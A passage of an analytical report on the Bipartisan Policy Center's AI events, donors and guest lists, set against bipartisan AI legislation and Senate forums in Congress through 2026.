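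The question about sharing the gains went somewhat further than BPC's 2020 paper on the workforce, which had concentrated on training. Training may help workers move into better jobs, but it doesn't determine whether a company that produces more with the same staff raises wages, cuts prices or keeps the profit.

Soroushian then moderated an expert panel with Guy Ben-Ishai of Google; Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies; and Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto. He was due to ask about AI's effects on jobs and incomes, and about how companies can best use the technology. The panel included nobody from a trade union, and neither did BPC's 2020 list of contributors.

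Four days after the event, the Bipartisan Policy Center told a Commerce Department agency that impact assessments and similar tools should stay flexible and build on existing resources. The center's basic position was the same as the year before, despite the arrival of ChatGPT.

BPC returned to the subject of regulation on September 14, almost certainly in 2023, a day after the Senate's first closed forum on AI. BPC's *The Future of AI Governance* announces a panel with Vogel, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, Robert Strayer of a technology trade association and Ryan Costello, a Pennsylvania Republican who had left the House in 2019. The topics included testing and oversight, the role of federal agencies, and whether Congress should legislate or rely on "soft law", meaning standards and guidance that are not legally binding. Costello could explain how House Republicans might see these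 questions. No account of the speakers' answers was found.

### Elections, health care and work since 2024

The conversation with Kelly and Obernolte is the latest BPC event on AI with a sitting member of Congress on record as a speaker. None turned up for 2024, 2025 or 2026, but BPC may have held others, because its listings are incomplete. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Technology Policy* lists six past events from July 2022 to June 2024 and omits the one with Kelly and Obernolte.

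Two of the 2024 events had AI in their titles: "Elections in the Age of AI" on April 24, and an online panel on digital literacy on May 28. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Evolution of Digital Literacy in the Age of AI* said professors and technology experts on the panel would discuss social media feeds, online security and federal proposals to teach people about AI.

Much of BPC's other AI work that year took place without an audience. It started AI 101, a training programme for congressional staff, which partly fulfilled Kelly's 2020 wish that Congress educate itself. It also ran five tabletop exercises in five states, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) says the exercises were meant to show how AI might threaten elections and to build the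 relationships needed to respond. Such exercises can also reveal gaps, such as two offices not knowing whom to call, that are hard to discover from a panel discussion.

An April 2024 meeting on health care, held with the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, produced the most detailed published discussion. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Transparency in Health Care AI* doesn't name who took part. The participants started from the fact that an approved drug or device stays the same, while an AI system may change after approval. Some suggested approving AI systems repeatedly, or testing them with something like the licensing exams that doctors take.

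Some participants thought doctors and patients needed to understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions before trusting it. Others cared more about whether it gets good results, and the group heard that simplifying a system to make it explainable could make it less capable. Results are a good guide when somebody can check them, as with a diagnosis that later tests confirm, but not in cases like Foster's refused mortgages. The participants spent much of their time on a similar case, insurers' use of AI to review claims, and complained of unclear denials and weak oversight. They didn't settle whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital should be liable for an AI system's mistake, but all agreed that the law had to adapt.

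In 2025 BPC returned to the subject of jobs. In February it launched a Commission on the American Workforce with Democrats, Republicans, governors, and business and education leaders. On July 30 it held a webinar with officials from the Departments of Education and Labor, whom the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Webinar* (2025) doesn't name. The officials were to explain the Trump administration's approach to federal workforce programmes, which agencies had been reviewing under an April order from the president. A panel would then discuss how states could carry out federal policy. BPC cited AI as one reason for the event, alongside older problems in education and training.

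The commission released its blueprint after about a year of work. In an opinion piece for Fox News, BPC's president, Margaret Spellings, wrote that AI had "clarified the urgency" of existing failures. She wrote that seven in ten employers could not fill their openings and that 37 million Americans had some college education but no credential. The commission proposed a Talent Advisory Council to bring scattered federal programmes together, better data on which courses lead to well-paid jobs, and affordable childcare and paid family leave. Spellings acknowledged that nobody can say which jobs AI will transform. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for measures that would help whatever happens, but it also means that hardly anything in the plan is specific to AI.

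One of the commission's proposals, "skills savings accounts", resembled the Lifelong Learning Accounts in BPC's first AI paper. Workers would get a tax advantage for saving towards training and could keep the account when they changed jobs. Both kinds of account would do least for people who can't afford to save or who owe too little tax to benefit much from the tax advantage.

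## How well the events worked as a meeting place for the two parties

BPC's AI events were bipartisan in the basic sense that each of the three with sitting members of Congress on record as speakers had one from each party.

| Event | Date | Democrat | Republican | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | October 2019 | Bill Foster, Illinois | Will Hurd, Texas | House |
| An AI National Strategy for Congress | August 2020 | Robin Kelly, Illinois | Will Hurd, Texas | House |
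| Emerging Technology and the Workforce | June 2023 | Robin Kelly, Illinois | Jay Obernolte, California | House |

Hurd and Kelly took four of the six places between them, and no senator took any. BPC had no trouble getting senators for other subjects. Its July 2024 summit on climate and trade featured four senators, two from each party, and it hosted 89 members of Congress at public and private events that year, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The AI work started with the leaders of a House subcommittee, which may be why only House members took part in the events. Aides to two Democratic senators contributed to the 2020 papers.

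### What the pairing did

A congressional aide who watched Hurd and Kelly in 2020 could see that co-sponsoring their resolution would not mean joining the other party's project. That is useful in Congress, where members often look at a bill's sponsors before its text. The final resolution's co-sponsors were evenly split between the parties, which suggests that at least a few members understood this.

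Hurd and Kelly had already led a subcommittee together before they worked with BPC. Kelly talked about Hurd's 2 a.m. voicemails and said of his retirement, "He loves me so much, he's leaving me." BPC supported this existing partnership rather than creating it, by providing an audience, a staff and a set of papers.

BPC has a separate programme for members who don't know each other, the American Congressional Exchange, in which a Democrat and a Republican visit each other's districts. It counts 64 participants from 27 states since 2018, many of whom had no earlier relationship, and credits them with introducing dozens of bills and passing four. Some of those bills would presumably have been introduced anyway. Still, spending two or three days in an opponent's district is a harder test of whether two members can work together than spending an hour on stage with a friend.

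The pairs also included no one who disagreed with the shared programme. A Democrat who wanted to break up the big technology companies, or a Republican who opposed doubling research spending, would have given Hurd and Kelly something to negotiate. None of the outside experts at the three events represented a union or a civil rights group, though civil rights groups had helped with the 2020 papers.

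### The forecast of August 2020

Grumet told Hurd and Kelly that people had commented that Congress didn't understand AI well enough "to be partisan yet", and asked them whether that would change.

Kelly replied that Congress "looks kind of ugly" from outside but that members get along much better than people think. She didn't expect AI to become very partisan, because Presidents Obama and Trump had both invested in it and everyone wanted the country to stay ahead.

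Hurd agreed. He thought all his colleagues recognised the threat from China's government and the need for American leadership in technology. He cited cybersecurity as a precedent, because it had stayed bipartisan after the theft of some 24 million records, including his own, from the federal personnel office. He also thought Congress was well equipped to deal with the ethics of AI because it had debated right and wrong since it began. That history should have made him less confident, since Congress has debated some moral questions for generations without the parties coming any closer.

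Hurd was right about China. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as Congress's main concern about AI. It also describes state AI laws, and what Congress should do about them, as a major subject of dispute.

That battle is over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and at first it crossed party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed freeze on state AI laws from the Republican tax and spending bill. Republican leaders kept trying. Four Republican senators discussed AI at a Townhall Media event in a Capitol Hill bar in April 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) reported an emerging consensus that the federal government needed to head off state regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that September of a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws",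 the same worry Parker had raised at BPC in 2019.

Members of both parties could accept a single national rule if they liked its contents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted one that would protect children and creators, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event*. The harder question is whether Congress would replace state laws with strict federal rules or with very little regulation.

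The party divide was clearer on September 29, 2026, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a safety bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, whereas no one had objected to Hurd and Kelly's resolution in 2020. He argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

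Yet Cruz was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were already pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

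Obernolte, BPC's Republican guest in 2023, knew more about AI than most of his colleagues and was promoting a comprehensive AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. His case does not fit well with the theory Grumet relayed, which implies that members will become partisan as they learn more. The fights seem to have been over proposals that would bind companies or states, which the 2020 resolution did not do.

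Many of these pairs faced resistance from Republican leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates several of the new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks. Fear led those members to work together faster than years of panels had, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what they should do.

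Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and some on their side want to go much further than most of the bipartisan bills. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also supports a pause and wants a joint committee of both parties and both chambers, modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. Moran is starting a House caucus on AI safety with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Hurd and Kelly were right that members would keep finding partners in the other party, but they were too optimistic about how much those partners could get everyone else to accept.

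### Closed forums and other public events

The Senate tried a different format in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary hearings, where each member gets five minutes for questions, were too slow for AI. He organised nine AI Insight Forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans.

The first Senate AI Insight Forum took place behind closed doors. Other senators could attend but could not speak or ask questions, MeriTalk reported, whereas viewers of BPC's 2020 programming could submit questions by live chat. Rounds hoped that privacy would make the guests "a little bit more candid". That is reasonable, since chief executives have good reason not to admit weaknesses in public. But outsiders can't check what anyone conceded. They also can't verify Sen. Martin Heinrich's statement, quoted in his office's *Heinrich Convenes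 First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, that the conversation did not fall into partisan lines "in any way".

The forums had a wider range of guests. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group counts more than 150 experts across the nine sessions and says it sought out labour unions and civil rights leaders. The Office of Sen. Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* shows that even the session on national security included a union president, Matthew Biggs of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers.

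The four senators published the guests' written statements and, in May 2024, a roadmap for the committees. In it they called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and listed areas where they thought the parties could agree. The roadmap, like BPC's resolution, was not binding. Heinrich had hoped for a legislative package in 2024, but Congress didn't pass one. BPC was still pleased with the process, and said in *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* that a "broad, multistakeholder approach" protects against shortsighted or knee-jerk policies. BPC's own public panels were too narrow to meet that standard.

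BPC does better in a comparison with the forum that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, held at the Capitol in May 2024. Two Republican senators, Young and Joni Ernst, and three House Democrats, Lieu, Beyer and Jim Himes, took part, more members than BPC had at all three of its events. But *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports that the Democrats shared a panel while Young and Ernst each spoke with the group's president. Himes wanted a federal privacy law before anything else, and Ernst wanted guardrails that wouldn't hinder new opportunities, but they apparently never had to answer each other. In 2020 BPC put Hurd and Kelly in the same conversation, where each could respond to the other.

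Gastfriend mentions neither audience questions nor a policy paper. BPC took questions in 2019 and 2020, and in 2020 it had four papers and a draft resolution to discuss. Being open to the public is less distinctive on its own. When the Brookings Institution hosted Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in March 2026, online viewers could e-mail questions, and Brookings published a full transcript, *A Conversation with Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026). No Republican member of Congress took part in that event.

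### Donors and the small circle

Each of BPC's three AI events with members of Congress included someone from a company that has given BPC money. Cotiviti's chief executive spoke in 2019, Workday's Washington director moderated in 2020, and a Google economist joined the panel in 2023. The events themselves had no known sponsors, though BPC reports how many sponsors its larger summits have (ten for the 2024 housing summit, for instance).

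BPC publishes a list of its donors by size of gift. In 2024 Google gave at least $1 million, Amazon between $500,000 and $999,999, Nvidia between $50,000 and $99,999, and OpenAI between $10,000 and $24,999. BPC's revenue that year was $35.7 million, so a gift of exactly $1 million would be just under 3% of it. Several foundations gave as much as Google or more than Amazon. BPC could survive losing any one of the AI companies as a donor, though the loss would be noticeable.

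The worry about donors is older than BPC's AI work. *Bipartisan Policy Center*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that tracks the fossil fuel industry, quotes a 2013 charge from Harvard's ethics centre that BPC advocates policies that benefit its donors "under the guise of independent scholarship". Critics now have a newer example in Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared with Spellings in September 2024 to launch BPC's project on AI and energy. The following April, Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that Nvidia had commissioned a BPC report that played down fears about data centres' demand for electricity.

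In March 2024, BPC launched its AI training for congressional staff with Google as lead sponsor. Tom Romanoff, who ran BPC's technology project, told The Hill (*Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed 'AI 101' for Congress*) that Google had played no part in writing the curriculum and that BPC kept its "fierce independence" from funders. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sits on BPC's President's Council.

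No evidence has surfaced that a donor changed the text of an AI paper, and BPC has taken positions that technology companies might dislike, such as telling NIST that developers should face consequences for missing clear standards. But editorial independence doesn't ensure a balanced guest list. A company can benefit considerably from sitting beside a member of Congress while its critics are absent, even if it has no influence over BPC's papers. Companies also have plenty of other ways to be heard. *Generative Influence*, by Tanglis and O'Grady, reports that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI.

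At the 2020 launch, Schmidt praised CSET and CNAS, the two research centres that had worked on BPC's papers, then made a related complaint that the group of people having the conversation was "too small". BPC had divided up the subject much as his own commission had, which he put down to "common wisdom or common delusion, hopefully common wisdom". He then mentioned that two of his commissioners were associated with CSET and CNAS.

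One of those commissioners, Jason Matheny, is also among the nine people from CSET whom the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) thanks for help with the papers, more than from any other organisation. CSET and CNAS supplied two of the three experts who discussed the papers at the launch. DeSmog lists a total of $200,000 in donations to BPC from a Schmidt family fund over the years. Schmidt's remedy was for more people to join organisations like CSET and CNAS, which would enlarge the circle of people involved but probably wouldn't bring in people who disagree with them.
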